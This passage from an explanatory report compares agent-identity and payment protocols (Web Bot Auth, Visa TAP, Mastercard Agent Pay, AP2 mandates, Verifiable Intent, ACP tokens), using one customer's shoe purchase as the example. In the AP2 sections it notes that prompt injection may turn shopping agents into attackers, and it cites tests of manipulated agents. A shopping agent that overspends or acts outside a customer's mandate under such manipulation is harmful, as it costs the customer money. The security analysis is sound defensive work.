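| Does the identity survive a change of platform? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Work for the operator | High | None | Low |

Singh reports that at least one widely used verification programme treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent, so operators that share a directory can also share an identity. Suppose keys.example published keys for 500 operators and one operator's agent hoarded stock. A shop that blocked keys.example would also block the other 499 operators. Singh recommends giving each operator a separate subdomain, such as smallbot.keys.example, which works with existing verifiers. A shop could instead set its policy by address and key thumbprint together, but it would then lose track of an operator that changed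 its key.

The shop also depends on the host's honesty and security. A host that never receives the private keys cannot sign with them, but an attacker who breaks into the host could publish a new key under an operator's name. Singh therefore wants hosts to keep a public log of every change and to disclose what they check about each operator. A host might check only that the operator holds the key, or also that it controls a domain, or it might verify the operator's legal identity. Only the legal check ties the key to a named company, and the shop has to trust that the host carried it out.

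Singh prefers cache lifetimes of a few minutes for shared directories, where removing a user's key is routine. Singh's software uses five minutes.

Verifiers differ in what they accept and enforce, which affects operators of every size. As of Singh's July 2026 draft, at least one major verifier accepted only an older form of the Signature-Agent header, so it rejected the form Maya's agent used. Singh had observed no verifier that enforced the optional signatures that let a directory prove it holds the private keys matching the public keys it advertises.

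### Agent cards

A bare key directory contains no contact details or description of the agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose an *agent card* for this purpose. A card for Maya's agent might read:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/card",
  "client_name": "Agent Example",
  "contacts": ["mailto:support@agent.example"],
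  "jwks_uri": "https://agent.example/.well-known/\
http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "expected-user-agent": "AgentExample/1.0"
  }
}
```

The trigger "fetcher" means the agent visits pages when a user asks, while "crawler" means it scans them on its own. Other fields can give the expected traffic and how the agent will use the data it collects.

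The operator writes all of this about itself. The shop must check that client_id matches the address it fetched the card from, but Mallory could pass that check with a card at mallory.example that gives the name "Agent Example". Once a shop trusts the address, it can use the card, for instance, to find whom to contact when an agent misbehaves.

Guerreiro and colleagues also define registries, which are lists of card addresses that anyone may maintain, even as a text file on GitHub. A registry helps shops discover agents, but Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list properties that are not theirs. How much a listing should count in an agent's favour depends on who admits agents to the registry and on what terms.

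### Signature-Key

Web Bot Auth always asks the agent for a web address. A rival header, Signature-Key, lets the agent choose how to deliver its key. Hardt and Meunier (2026), in *HTTP Signature Keys*, define eight schemes, and each gives the shop a different reason to trust the key:

- The agent can put the public key in the request itself. The shop can then recognise the same key next time, but has no name for its holder.
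- It can give a web address where the shop finds the key, much as in Web Bot Auth.
- It can send a statement in which another party vouches for the key.
- It can send a certificate chain, like the ones websites use for encrypted connections.

The remaining schemes are mostly variations on these, such as one that refers to a statement the shop has already stored. The signature must cover the Signature-Key header, because otherwise an intermediary could attach a different identity to the request without breaking the signature. The shop can also announce which schemes it accepts, so an agent doesn't have to guess.

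The flexibility leaves more for the merchant to decide. If shop.example accepted keys sent within requests, Maya's order could have a valid signature that isn't linked to any company. A merchant that wants to know who operates the agent would have to require one of the other schemes.

The two proposals are not strictly in competition, since Meunier is an author of both and the Web Bot Auth draft leaves Signature-Key to a separate document. In February, Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether it wanted to adopt Signature-Key, which then had four schemes. In early September the IETF still listed it as a candidate for adoption.

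### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, once the verifier has fetched the address, a valid signature proves only that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". For Maya's order, this means that someone holding the private key `Kx3v...9Qs` signed the seven components the agent chose, and that agent.example published the matching public key, but the message could still be a replay.

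The proof does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It ties the key to an address without establishing which company controls that address. If the real operator uses agent.example, a fraudster could register agents.example, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. The shop must learn the real operator's address in some other way, such as from a contract or the company's own documentation.

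A badly behaved operator can abandon its address and start again at a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want shops to recognise them. The working group discussed a separate proposal for anonymous bots in July 2026, according to its meeting agenda (IETF, 2026).

A request may also involve more than one company. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* notes that some agents use a remote browser that another firm runs on its own computers. The agent's operator and the browser firm can both sign the same request, and the browser firm's signature can cover the agent's. This gives the shop evidence that the browser firm forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator authorised the browser firm to act for it.

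### The signature identifies the operator, not Maya

The signature does not identify the customer the agent is working for. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service. A key for each person would expose personal information and let shops track that person from site to site. The advice was a binding rule until the revision of August 2026.

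An operator that follows the advice might sign for all its customers with one key. If agent.example orders shoes for Maya and a coat for her neighbour Tom, shop.example sees the same address and keyid on both orders. It can use the signature to admit or block agent.example as a whole, but not to recognise Maya as a returning customer or refuse Tom alone.

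## How a signed request says which customer the agent is shopping for

Card networks are well placed to tell a shop which customer an agent is acting for, because every card payment already passes through them. Visa (2025) developed the Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) with Cloudflare and announced it on 14 October 2025. TAP uses an HTTP Message Signature to identify the agent and adds two signed objects, one about the customer and one about the payment.

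Suppose Maya pays with a Visa card and agent.example has registered its agent with Visa. Her purchase could then involve all of these parts:

| Part | Main contents | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request signature | The site and page, the time, a nonce, the key identifier, and a tag for browsing or paying | agent.example |
| Customer object | An identity token for Maya, plus details such as her device or location | agent.example, though Visa issues the token inside |
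| Payment container | Payment data, such as a token that replaces the card number | agent.example, though Visa issues the payment token |

The two objects are optional, according to *Agentic commerce needs an identity layer*, a comparison of payment schemes by Didit, a company that sells identity checks. A shop can therefore verify a TAP signature without learning anything about Maya.

### The request signature

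Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes keys on its own domain. Under TAP, Visa hosts the key directory for the agents it has registered (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). A successful lookup therefore shows that the key belongs to an agent Visa has approved. A fraudster who registered the lookalike domain agents.example would also need Visa's approval, but the shop now depends on Visa to check agents properly.

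When Maya's agent opens the shoe page, its request might look like this, with illustrative values:

```
GET /shoes?size=10 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path")\
  ;created=1795791000;expires=1795791060;nonce="Lp4c...9Zw"\
  ;keyid="Kx3v...9Qs";alg="ed25519";tag="agent-browser-auth"
Signature: sig2=:Hn2s...TgA==:
```

The tag `agent-browser-auth` means that the agent is browsing. At checkout, the tag changes to `agent-payer-auth`. Cloudflare's *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*, which introduces an experimental TAP toolkit for merchants, recommends accepting only the browsing tag on product pages and only the paying tag at checkout. Otherwise an agent could use a signature made for browsing to place an order. At this point shop.example knows that an approved agent is looking at shoes, but not for whom. The tag is the operator's statement of what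 its agent is doing, so it is not evidence that Maya asked for anything.

This signature covers only the site and the path, so it would not protect details in the query or the body. Published descriptions of TAP put the customer's details in different places. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the notes to its sample code, describes identifiers in the query of the web address. Mastercard's documentation for merchants, which also covers Visa's scheme, describes an object in the body with its own signature.

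Details in the query are protected from alteration only if the request signature covers them. Cloudflare notes that implementations include the query in `@path` "in practice despite the RFC". A shop whose software follows the RFC exactly would fail to verify such signatures, and a shop that received a signature covering the path without the query could accept an altered email address.

### The customer object

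An object in the body suits a later step than opening a page, such as adding the shoes to the cart. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* lists six fields for Visa's version, called the Agentic Consumer Recognition Object. For Maya it might contain:

```
"agenticConsumer": {
  "nonce": "Wd8k...3Rf",
  "idToken": "eyJh...8sQ",
  "contextualData": {"device": "...", "location": "..."},
  "kid": "Kx3v...9Qs",
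  "alg": "ed25519",
  "signature": "Bq7f...WgA=="
}
```

The names inside `contextualData` are illustrative. The `idToken` is a JSON Web Token, a compact signed statement in a standard format, and it contains an identifier for the customer. To use it, shop.example follows these steps:

1. Compare the object's nonce with the nonce in the signature on the cart request. They must match.
2. Verify the object's signature with the key named in `kid`, which must be the key that signed the request.
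3. Verify the identity token with Visa's public key. Check that the token has not expired, that Visa issued it and, where applicable, that it names shop.example as its intended recipient.
4. Take the customer identifier from the token and look for a matching customer record.

The shared nonce and key tie the object to one request. If Mallory copied the object from Maya's request into a different one, the nonces would not match, and changing the nonce inside the object would break its signature. This does not protect other data sent alongside the object. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide to extending TAP, warns that an intermediary could replace an additional object without detection if that object had no signature of its own.

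Once the checks succeed, if Maya is a returning customer, the shop can credit her loyalty account, give her a member's price or suggest shoes like the pair she bought last year. If she is new, it can create a record under the identifier and recognise her next time.

### Who vouches for Maya

The agent's own key signs the customer object, so the object by itself shows the shop only what agent.example claims about Maya. The same is true of everything in `contextualData`. If the operator sends the wrong location or another person's loyalty number, the signature is still valid.

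The identity token is stronger evidence because, according to Mastercard, the card network issues and signs it, so the operator can't forge one. The shop therefore has Visa's assurance that the identifier belongs to a particular customer, though how reliable that assurance is depends on what Visa checked.

The operator does part of the checking. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, the networks certify agents partly on whether they confirm the customer's identity and get explicit authorisation before buying. The customer signs in to the agent's platform, which then asks the network for a payment token. Visa's programme adds a passkey challenge, according to Cloudflare. A passkey is a private key, stored on a device or in an account, that its owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Intelligent Commerce* describes a service, still in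 pilot, that ties a payment token to the cardholder's device or browser.

These steps could establish that someone able to unlock Maya's phone approved the use of a card enrolled there. Didit cautions that TAP's customer signal is not automatically equivalent to fresh proof of identity. Didit sells such proof, but the distinction is sound. For running shoes, the evidence is probably better than the password most shops accept, but a shop selling age-restricted goods would need to know more about the customer.

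A shop can't tell from the token checks Mastercard prescribes which of these steps took place. The checks establish who issued the token, whether it is current and, sometimes, whom it is for. Mastercard's own token is compatible with the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, which has optional fields for when and how a person signed in, but Mastercard's checks don't include reading them.

The signatures also leave a weakness, because Visa signs the token but the operator adds the nonce. Suppose a dishonest operator with an approved agent obtained a copy of Maya's token. It could put the token in a new object, add a fresh nonce and sign the result with its own registered key. The nonces and keys would match, so the shop could detect the substitution only if the token itself contained something to reveal it, such as the name of the agent it was issued to. If the token also named the intended shop,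 the operator at least couldn't use it at other shops.

Shops need to take similar care when linking the token to an existing account. Mastercard suggests that they match customers "via email or other matching criteria". If a stranger enrols their own card with an agent but gives Maya's email address, and nobody verifies the address, a shop that matches on email alone could give the stranger's agent access to Maya's loyalty points and order history. The shop could avoid this by asking Maya to log in once and confirm the link.

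### The payment container

The agent is now ready to pay $112. Its checkout request has the tag `agent-payer-auth`, a new nonce and, if the shop supports it, a payment container. Like the customer object, the container has its own nonce, key identifier, algorithm and signature. The rest of the checkout depends on how the shop takes payment. Lohe and Allen mention payment by network token, by ordinary guest checkout in a browser, and by micropayment.

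In a guest checkout, the agent types a *payment token* into the card-number field. The token stands in for the real card number and has the same format. The shop's payment processor sends it to the network, which looks up the card. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells merchants to check the container's signature, its nonce and a *credential hash*. To check the credential hash, the shop hashes the payment details it received and compares the result with the hash in the container. A match shows that the details in the form are the ones the operator's signature covers.

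An agent can also send the payment data directly. Cloudflare's sample order includes an object like this, with the values changed here:

```
"payment": {
  "network": "visa",
  "token_pan": "4000...7719",
  "token_expiry": "11/29",
  "cryptogram": "Qm5x...AAA",
  "eci": "05",
  "token_requestor_id": "4001...2086"
}
```

The `token_pan` is the payment token, which Visa limits to this shop and amount. The `cryptogram` is a one-time code that the network checks when it receives the payment. The `eci` value indicates how the cardholder was authenticated, and the last field identifies the company that requested the token. The shop passes these details to its processor, as it would for Apple Pay. The processor can still decline the payment, for example if Maya's account has too little money.

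This sample object has no signature of its own, unlike the container that Legal Context Protocol describes. The payment details, price and delivery address in the same body would therefore be protected from tampering only if the request signature covers the body's digest. Lib.rs' *TAP-MCP Bridge* (2025), an open-source implementation of TAP, also encrypts the container so that intermediaries without the decryption key can't read the payment data.

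Under Visa's notes, the agent can also send a Payment Account Reference, an identifier for the card account that stays the same when the payment token changes. The shop can use it to recognise a card Maya has saved there. But Mastercard tells merchants that agents may not pay with saved cards, even after logging in to the customer's account, because the bank that issued the card could not see that an agent had made the purchase.

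By the end of checkout, shop.example can know which agent placed the order, which network customer it named and how it intends to pay. Cloudflare's sample order lists the goods and the total but has no field for the customer's instructions, so the shop would not learn that Maya wanted to spend at most $120.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, follows much the same pattern. During registration the operator creates a key pair and places the public key in Mastercard's directory. The agent then signs its requests under Web Bot Auth. The main differences are in the labels and the customer object:

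| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Tag while browsing | agent-browser-auth | Agent-pay-auth |
| Tag while paying | agent-payer-auth | Agent-pay-auth |
| Customer object | Agentic Consumer Recognition Object | Agent User Identity |
| Identity token | idToken, issued by Visa | mastercardIdToken, issued by Mastercard |
| Device and location details | In contextualData | No field listed |

Lohe and Allen wrote that the tags in both schemes show whether an agent is browsing or purchasing. Mastercard's documentation instead gives the same tag, `Agent-pay-auth`, for every stage, so a shop would have to work out the stage from the page requested.

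For payment, Mastercard issues an *Agentic Token*. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained* describes it as bound to one agent and limited to one session and merchant. The agent can type it into a normal card form, so a shop can take the payment without changing anything. That shop learns only what the form contains about the agent or customer, but the card issuer can see that an agent made the purchase. To recognise Maya, a shop has to check the signatures and process the identity object.

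Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* also offers merchants data about the purchase itself, including the cart, any transaction limits and whether the agent acted autonomously. Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for recording a customer's instructions, is a separate layer.

American Express's scheme makes it clearer who checked the customer. Under the scheme, launched in April 2026, cardholders choose in the Amex app which agents may act for them, and can review those links later. American Express is usually both the card network and the issuer, so Maya would approve the agent with the company that holds her account.

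### What is live, and whether the schemes work together

Registered agents are making live payments. Agent Pay reached all US Mastercard holders in November 2025, according to Eco, and Mastercard reports completed transactions in Thailand and Latin America. Visa began a pilot of Intelligent Commerce Connect, a related service, in April 2026 and aimed for general availability that June. Cloudflare's toolkit, however, carries a warning against its use for production traffic. Shops may not be receiving signed customer objects with these live payments, because an agent can pay with a token through an ordinary form.

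An operator that serves both Visa and Mastercard holders must currently register with both networks, and a shop must recognise both sets of tags. Even documents from the networks and their partners contain errors in the tags. Mastercard's sample verification code accepts only Visa's two tags, so it would reject the sample request earlier in the same guide, which has Mastercard's tag. Lohe and Allen's sample browsing request has the generic tag `web-bot-auth`, which fails the tag check they describe below it.

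In September 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported a joint effort to simplify agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces. Ant International, a payments company, had already given Visa feedback on TAP, according to *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* (Help Net Security).

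Tags and field names should be easier to agree on than customer identity, because the schemes already share Web Bot Auth and link their objects in the same way. If Maya uses her Visa card in November and her Mastercard in December, shop.example may receive two unrelated identifiers and create two customer records. Mastercard advises shops to store the issuer beside each identifier and link the records later, but linking them brings back the problem of matching people by email.

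### The privacy cost of recognition

Maya already has to give the shop her name and address to buy shoes online. An agent that identifies her to the shop mainly lets it know who she is sooner and track her more easily.

A person can look around a shop without logging in, but an agent that sends the customer object early identifies Maya before she has decided to buy anything. Mastercard tells merchants to accept identity tokens at the personalisation stage, before checkout, and to use them for recommendations and personalised prices. Its examples are discounts for loyalty members, but a shop that knows what Maya has paid before could also show her agent a higher price. She would be unlikely to notice because she never sees the page.

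Mastercard lists tracking across merchants among the risks. Its remedy is for shops to use the network's identifiers only for their intended purpose, which relies on the shops' good behaviour. A network could instead give each shop a different identifier for Maya, as OpenID Connect allows. This would make it harder for two shops to compare records, but it would help little if the agent also sent her email address, phone number or Payment Account Reference, which are the same at every shop.

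Content delivery networks may also receive the data. Patrick Sullivan of Akamai, which runs one, said that merchants must now validate both the agent and the consumer behind it, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Visa and Akamai partner on fraud prevention for agentic commerce* (2025). Akamai does this before a request reaches the shop, by combining TAP with its own behavioural data. A company that filters traffic for thousands of shops could handle the same customer's identity at many of them. Identifiers in a web address are another risk, because web servers routinely log addresses.

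Visa says the identifiers pass to merchants with the customer's consent, but Cloudflare and Mastercard give merchants different advice on what to tell customers. Cloudflare's toolkit page says shops do not need to tell customers about any of this, because TAP works between servers and customers give consent in the agent's own interface. Mastercard asks shops to let customers see how the shop uses data provided by agents and to honour deletion requests. Mastercard's advice better suits a scheme that can send a shop a customer's phone number.

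Operators can limit the exposure because the customer object is separate from the request signature. Maya's agent could browse with only its request signature, then send the customer object once she has chosen a pair and wants her loyalty discount. If Visa issues an identity token that only shop.example can accept, the token can't be used at other shops, but Visa still learns where Maya is shopping, even if she buys nothing.

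## How a customer's permission is written down and signed

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Maya approves a *mandate*, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The mandate contains her $120 limit, and the companies handling her order check the order against the mandate before any money moves. The card networks' schemes don't require a signed request to include this limit.

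### Why permission needs its own signature

The operator signs the request, so the signature is equally valid whatever Maya asked for. The operator could add her instructions to the signed request, but the shop would then have only the operator's account of them.

Card payments could work without a record of the customer's permission when customers checked the cart and pressed the button themselves. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry association behind passkeys), writes that today's payment systems assume a person is present at checkout and offer little support for consent that software can read or for evidence of what a customer intended. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* adds that an agent may act on instructions it received hours or days earlier.

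Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which is drawing on it to develop a standard for purchases by agents. The version described here, 0.2, added support for purchases made while the customer is away, according to the Alliance.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 separates permission to buy from permission to pay. A *Checkout Mandate* covers the goods and goes to the shop. A *Payment Mandate* covers the money and goes to the payment companies, including the shop's payment processor and the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the payment details.

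Each mandate can be open or closed. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to choose, while a *closed* mandate approves one particular cart or payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the signatures and checks as follows:

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable shops and products | Maya's side | Shop |
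| Open Payment | Acceptable payees and amounts | Maya's side | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed Checkout | The exact cart | Maya's side if she is present, otherwise the agent | Shop |
| Closed Payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method | Maya's side if she is present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

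"Maya's side" can mean her own key or one the operator uses for her. The shop also signs the cart, which commits the shop to the goods and price.

Papers from early 2026 often use the names from AP2's first version, which had three mandates. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, describe them as the customer's signed goal, the shop's signed cart and the wallet's signed authorisation to pay. The old names correspond roughly to the current ones:

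| Earlier name | Closest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate, with spending limits in the open Payment Mandate |
| Cart Mandate | The shop's signed cart and the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |

### How the documents refer to one another

Separate documents would be of little use if an agent could pair permission to buy shoes with payment for a television. AP2 links them with hashes:

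```
open Checkout Mandate   <---------   open Payment Mandate
          ^                                    ^
          |                                    |
closed Checkout Mandate              closed Payment Mandate
          |                                    |
          +------->  shop's signed cart <------+
```

Each arrow means one document contains a hash of the other. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the same cart, so if the shop changes the price, the cart's hash changes and no longer matches either mandate. The upper row exists only when Maya is away.

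The split also protects Maya's privacy. The credential provider receives the hash of the cart but doesn't need to see what she is buying. It might still try to find out by hashing likely carts until one matched. AP2 prevents this by including unpredictable data in what is hashed. That data can come from the shop's signature if the shop signs the cart with ECDSA, which normally uses fresh random data for each signature. Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same cart and key, so a shop that used it would have to add a random value to the cart.

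The mandates are SD-JWTs, a kind of JSON Web Token in which the signer replaces some fields with hashes and the holder chooses which of those fields to reveal. If Maya had approved five shops, the agent could show shop.example its own entry and keep the other four hidden.

### Who signs for Maya

The agent drafts the mandate but must not be able to approve it. It passes the draft to a *trusted surface*, a screen that shows Maya the terms, confirms her identity and obtains her consent. The trusted surface could be part of a wallet, a phone's operating system or the agent's own app, but AP2 forbids using an AI model in the surface itself. Checks on mandates must also run in deterministic code, even at a shop that uses an AI model to talk to customers.

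AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to produce the signature:

- **User credential.** A bank or another issuer gives Maya a digital credential, which her wallet uses to sign the mandate. The shop trusts the issuer to ensure that the wallet asks for her consent, so it does not have to trust each operator separately.
- **Trusted agent provider.** The operator shows Maya the terms on its own trusted surface and signs with its own key. This needs no credential, but the shop must trust every operator whose mandates it accepts.

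With a user credential, the signature comes from a key that the issuer has tied to Maya. Under the trusted-provider arrangement, agent.example signs both the web request and the mandate, so the mandate is the operator's statement that Maya agreed. The mandate is still better evidence than the request alone, because it records the terms and the operator has to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key. But it gives little protection against a dishonest operator. AP2's sample mandates use this arrangement, and their signing key is labelled `agent-provider-key-1`.

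### Buying while the customer is present

If Maya is available to approve the final cart, the agent needs only closed mandates:

1. The agent fills a cart, and shop.example signs it.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate for that cart.
3. The trusted surface shows Maya the cart and the payment, checks her fingerprint or another proof of identity, and signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
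5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this cart. The processor and the shop then return signed receipts.

According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary checkout could often replace this procedure, since Maya approves the exact purchase either way. The main gain is a signed record that ties her approval to a particular cart.

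### Buying while the customer is away

Suppose instead that the shoes cost too much this morning, and Maya tells the agent to buy them if the price falls to $120 or less today. She will be in meetings, so she cannot approve the final cart.

The agent tells Maya how it has interpreted her request and drafts two open mandates. She approves them on the trusted surface and leaves. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The agent's signature shows which cart it chose, and the open mandates show that Maya let this agent choose within certain limits.

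If a shop cannot tell whether a cart meets the conditions, it can reply with the error `unresolved_constraint`. The agent can then ask Maya to return and approve the closed mandates directly.

Customers may be slower to accept purchases made in their absence. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of surveyed consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

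### Maya's mandate and two carts

The terms Maya approves at 09:00 might look like this. The example uses the fields in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate* pages, but omits the signature and hidden fields and shortens the agent's key.

```
Open Checkout Mandate
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
     "allowed": [{"name": "Shop Example",
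                  "website": "https://shop.example"}]},
    {"type": "checkout.line_items",
     "items": [{"id": "line_1", "quantity": 1,
       "acceptable_items": [
         {"id": "runner-blue-10", "title": "Blue, size 10"},
         {"id": "runner-grey-10", "title": "Grey, size 10"}]}]}
  ],
  "cnf": "agent's public key",
  "iat": 1795770000, "exp": 1795824000
}

Open Payment Mandate
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
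  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"name": "Shop Example",
                  "website": "https://shop.example"}]},
    {"type": "payment.amount_range",
     "currency": "USD", "max": 12000},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "Jd5s...7Lw"}
  ],
  "cnf": "agent's public key",
  "iat": 1795770000, "exp": 1795824000
}
```

The `constraints` are Maya's conditions. The maximum is in cents, so 12000 means $120. The long identifier in `payment.reference` is the hash of the open Checkout Mandate. Both mandates expire at midnight at the end of 27 November, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task.

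Now suppose the agent tries to buy the blue pair for $119 during a sale, or for $139 when there is no sale. The checks would come out as follows:

| Condition | Who checks it | $119 cart | $139 cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is on Maya's list | Shop | Pass | Pass |
| The cart contains one pair from her list | Shop | Pass | Pass |
| The payee is on her list | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
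| The total is at most 12,000 cents | Credential provider | Pass (11,900) | **Fail** (13,900) |
| The mandates have not expired | Both | Pass | Pass |

The $139 cart meets every condition the shop checks, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints, one for merchants and one for items. The price limit is in the other document. The credential provider enforces it by refusing to issue a payment token, and must return a signed receipt with an error. If the price falls to $119 before midnight, the agent can try again.

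Under this arrangement, the shop doesn't need to see Maya's $120 limit unless it also processes its own payments. This benefits Maya because a shop that knew her limit could charge her agent exactly that much.

The item check requires quantities to match exactly, so if the agent added a pair of socks, the cart would fail even if the total stayed below $120. But the check matches products only by their identifiers. AP2 has no built-in condition for "running shoes in size 10", so the agent must find suitable products before Maya signs. If shop.example used one identifier for a shoe in every size, a size 8 pair would pass. AP2's example avoids this by putting the size in the identifier.

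Developers can define other conditions, such as a delivery deadline, but verifiers must treat a condition as failed if they don't recognise it. This protects the customer, but few shops may accept a mandate with an unusual condition.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also covers repeated purchases, such as a monthly order with a total budget. Checking that budget requires a running total of earlier payments, which nobody can work out from the mandate alone.

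The same page is inconsistent about units of money. It defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It states no unit for the budget constraint, and the example there is 1000.00. If an operator wrote a budget of 12000 to mean $120 and the credential provider read it in dollars, the agent could spend $12,000.

### When nobody fills in the limits

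AP2 relies on constraints to limit the harm an agent can do. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It argues that constraint checks keep the worst-case effects of an agent's bad choice "strictly bounded".

The constraints set the limits, but the `constraints` field is optional. If the list is empty, any cart satisfies it. An otherwise valid open Payment Mandate with no constraints would let Maya's agent pay $139 or $1,390.

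Louck and colleagues found this omission in AP2's own sample code. Version 0.2.0 came with two shopping agents for developers to build on. The agent for absent customers set a list of allowed payees and a range of amounts, but the agent for customers who are present built both mandates without any constraints. Tests in AP2's software kit confirmed that an empty list of constraints produces no violations.

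A customer who is present approves closed mandates that give the actual price, which makes the omission less serious. AP2 doesn't call for constraints in that case, and Maya can refuse a $139 cart when she sees it. But if she approves the cart without noticing the price, no software compares it with the $120 she originally mentioned. The operator could reduce this risk by recording her limit at the start and checking the cart against it before asking for her approval.

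A developer who adapted that sample for purchases made while the customer is absent, without adding constraints, would create a much larger vulnerability. AP2 requires an open mandate to contain the agent's key, but not a maximum amount. Credential providers could protect customers by refusing open Payment Mandates that have no spending limit.

Constraints also don't help if they are wrong. The agent drafts them from its own understanding of the task, so it might write a limit of 22000 cents instead of 12000. Every later check would then enforce a $220 limit, unless Maya noticed the mistake on the trusted surface. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested manipulated shopping agents, makes the general point that AP2 secures how a transaction is executed but not the reasoning that produced it.

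A correct mandate also leaves some decisions to the shop. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) notes that a buyer can authorise a spending limit while the current cart is invalid, for example because an item has sold out. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that AP2 does not require verifiers to ensure that a mandate is used only once.

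### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as an open format for recording what a customer told an agent to do. Like AP2, it uses a chain of SD-JWTs. Mastercard contributed it to the same FIDO Alliance working group as AP2 in April 2026. The published specification is still a draft, version 0.1.

The format has three layers. According to Legal Context Protocol, in the identity layer the card issuer links the customer to a payment method with a credential valid for about a year. In the intent layer, the customer signs an authorisation that includes constraints. The FIDO Alliance says the complete record links the customer's identity and instructions to the resulting transaction. It also says the customer must first complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint check.

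For Maya's shoes, the record could therefore show that her bank recognised her as the cardholder, that she approved the $120 limit and that the agent placed a $119 order. Each company would see only the parts it needed.

Verifiable Intent differs from AP2 mainly in emphasis. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the format as providing evidence that an agent acted within the scope a person delegated. AP2 also specifies which companies must check each mandate before payment, which is why Kaushik calls it the "mandate and coordination layer".

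Verifiable Intent may help prevent bad purchases, although Louck and colleagues classify it as proof after the event, useful for settling disputes but not for prevention. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that when an agent acts on its own, the record lets a merchant judge whether to ask for more confirmation before completing the order. A merchant or card issuer that checked Maya's limit then could stop the $139 order. If nobody checked the record until she complained, it would only help establish what went wrong.

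### The payment token in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after AP2. It connects an AI assistant to a merchant's checkout, and merchants keep their own order systems and payment processing, according to Sfiris. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* calls the payment credential in Stripe's version the SharedPaymentToken.

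The token lets the merchant charge Maya without receiving her card number. It is a *scoped* credential, which means it works only for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. Stripe enforces these limits when the merchant tries to charge the token. If the maximum is $120, a $119 charge could go through, but a $139 charge would fail.

These limits resemble those in Maya's open Payment Mandate, but the token is a means of payment, not a signed record of her wishes. It has no list of acceptable shoes, so it would not stop the agent from spending $119 on the wrong pair. The token's maximum might also differ from Maya's. If the assistant puts a $139 pair in the cart and requests a token for $139, the charge is within the token's limit but above hers. She has authorised that charge only if the assistant showed her the total and she agreed to it.

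ACP's approach is simpler for a merchant because the payment company enforces the limits and the merchant doesn't have to evaluate a mandate. However, the merchant has less evidence of what the customer asked for.

### Preventing a bad purchase and proving what happened

The three designs would treat the $139 order differently:

| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | ACP's payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
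| What it records | Conditions, exact cart and payment | Identity, instructions and resulting transaction | Seller, maximum amount and expiry |
| Who enforces the limits | Shop and payment companies, each for its own mandate | Any party that checks the record before payment | Stripe |
| Does it stop the $139 order? | Yes, if the mandate contains Maya's $120 limit | Only if someone checks the limit in time | Yes, if the token's maximum is $120 |
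| Evidence afterwards | Mandates, signed cart and receipts | The signed record | A charge within the token's limits |

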